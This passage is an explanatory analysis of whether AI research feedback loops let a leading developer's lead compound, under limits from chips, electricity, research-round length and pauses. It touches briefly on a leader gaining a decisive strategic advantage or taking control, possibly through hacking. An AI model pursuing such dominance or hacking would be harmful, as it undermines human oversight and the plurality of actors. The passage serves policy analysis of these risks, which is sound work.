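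A shortage of chips lowers $b$, but it can raise $a$, because it favors whoever can buy the most chips. If $b$ is 0, $c$ is 0.75 and the leader's extra chips raise $a$ from 3 to 12 months a year, the lead settles at 16 months instead of 4. Because the lead stops growing, a chip shortage is better for plurality than a strong feedback loop, but 16 months might be long enough for the leader to take control in other ways.

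Electricity limits how many chips a developer can run. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits affect some competitors more than others, so a country that builds power stations and data centres more quickly could overtake one with better algorithms.

The length of each research round also limits the loop. An improvement helps the next round only after the developer has tested it and built it into a new model. If each improvement leads to 1.5 further ones and each round takes six months, the gains can grow by at most half every six months, however many chips or researchers the developer adds. Rivals can use those six months to copy the improvements.

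The loop could also run out of improvements. In Burtsev's model, the feedback always fades because research becomes so hard near the limits of a given approach, and a leader that slows down there gives its rivals time to catch up. A temporary loop could still be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if the leader stopped its rivals before the loop ended.

Whether a lead can compound depends partly on what the AI is good at. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in the economy as a whole. A developer far ahead in these tasks would still need factories, customers and other people's cooperation, though it might need them less if its advantage included hacking.

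Governments could deliberately slow the loop. Anthropic has called for a way to pause frontier AI development that countries can verify, and argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads. In the lead equation, a pause on research everywhere sets $a$ and $b$ to zero, and the lead shrinks as long as rivals can still copy. A pause that binds only the leader lets a rival overtake it, and if $b$ exceeds $c$, the rival's lead may start to compound. The riskiest version is a pause in which a government stops private developers but exempts its own project, which would then have their staff and chips and no competitors left to catch up.
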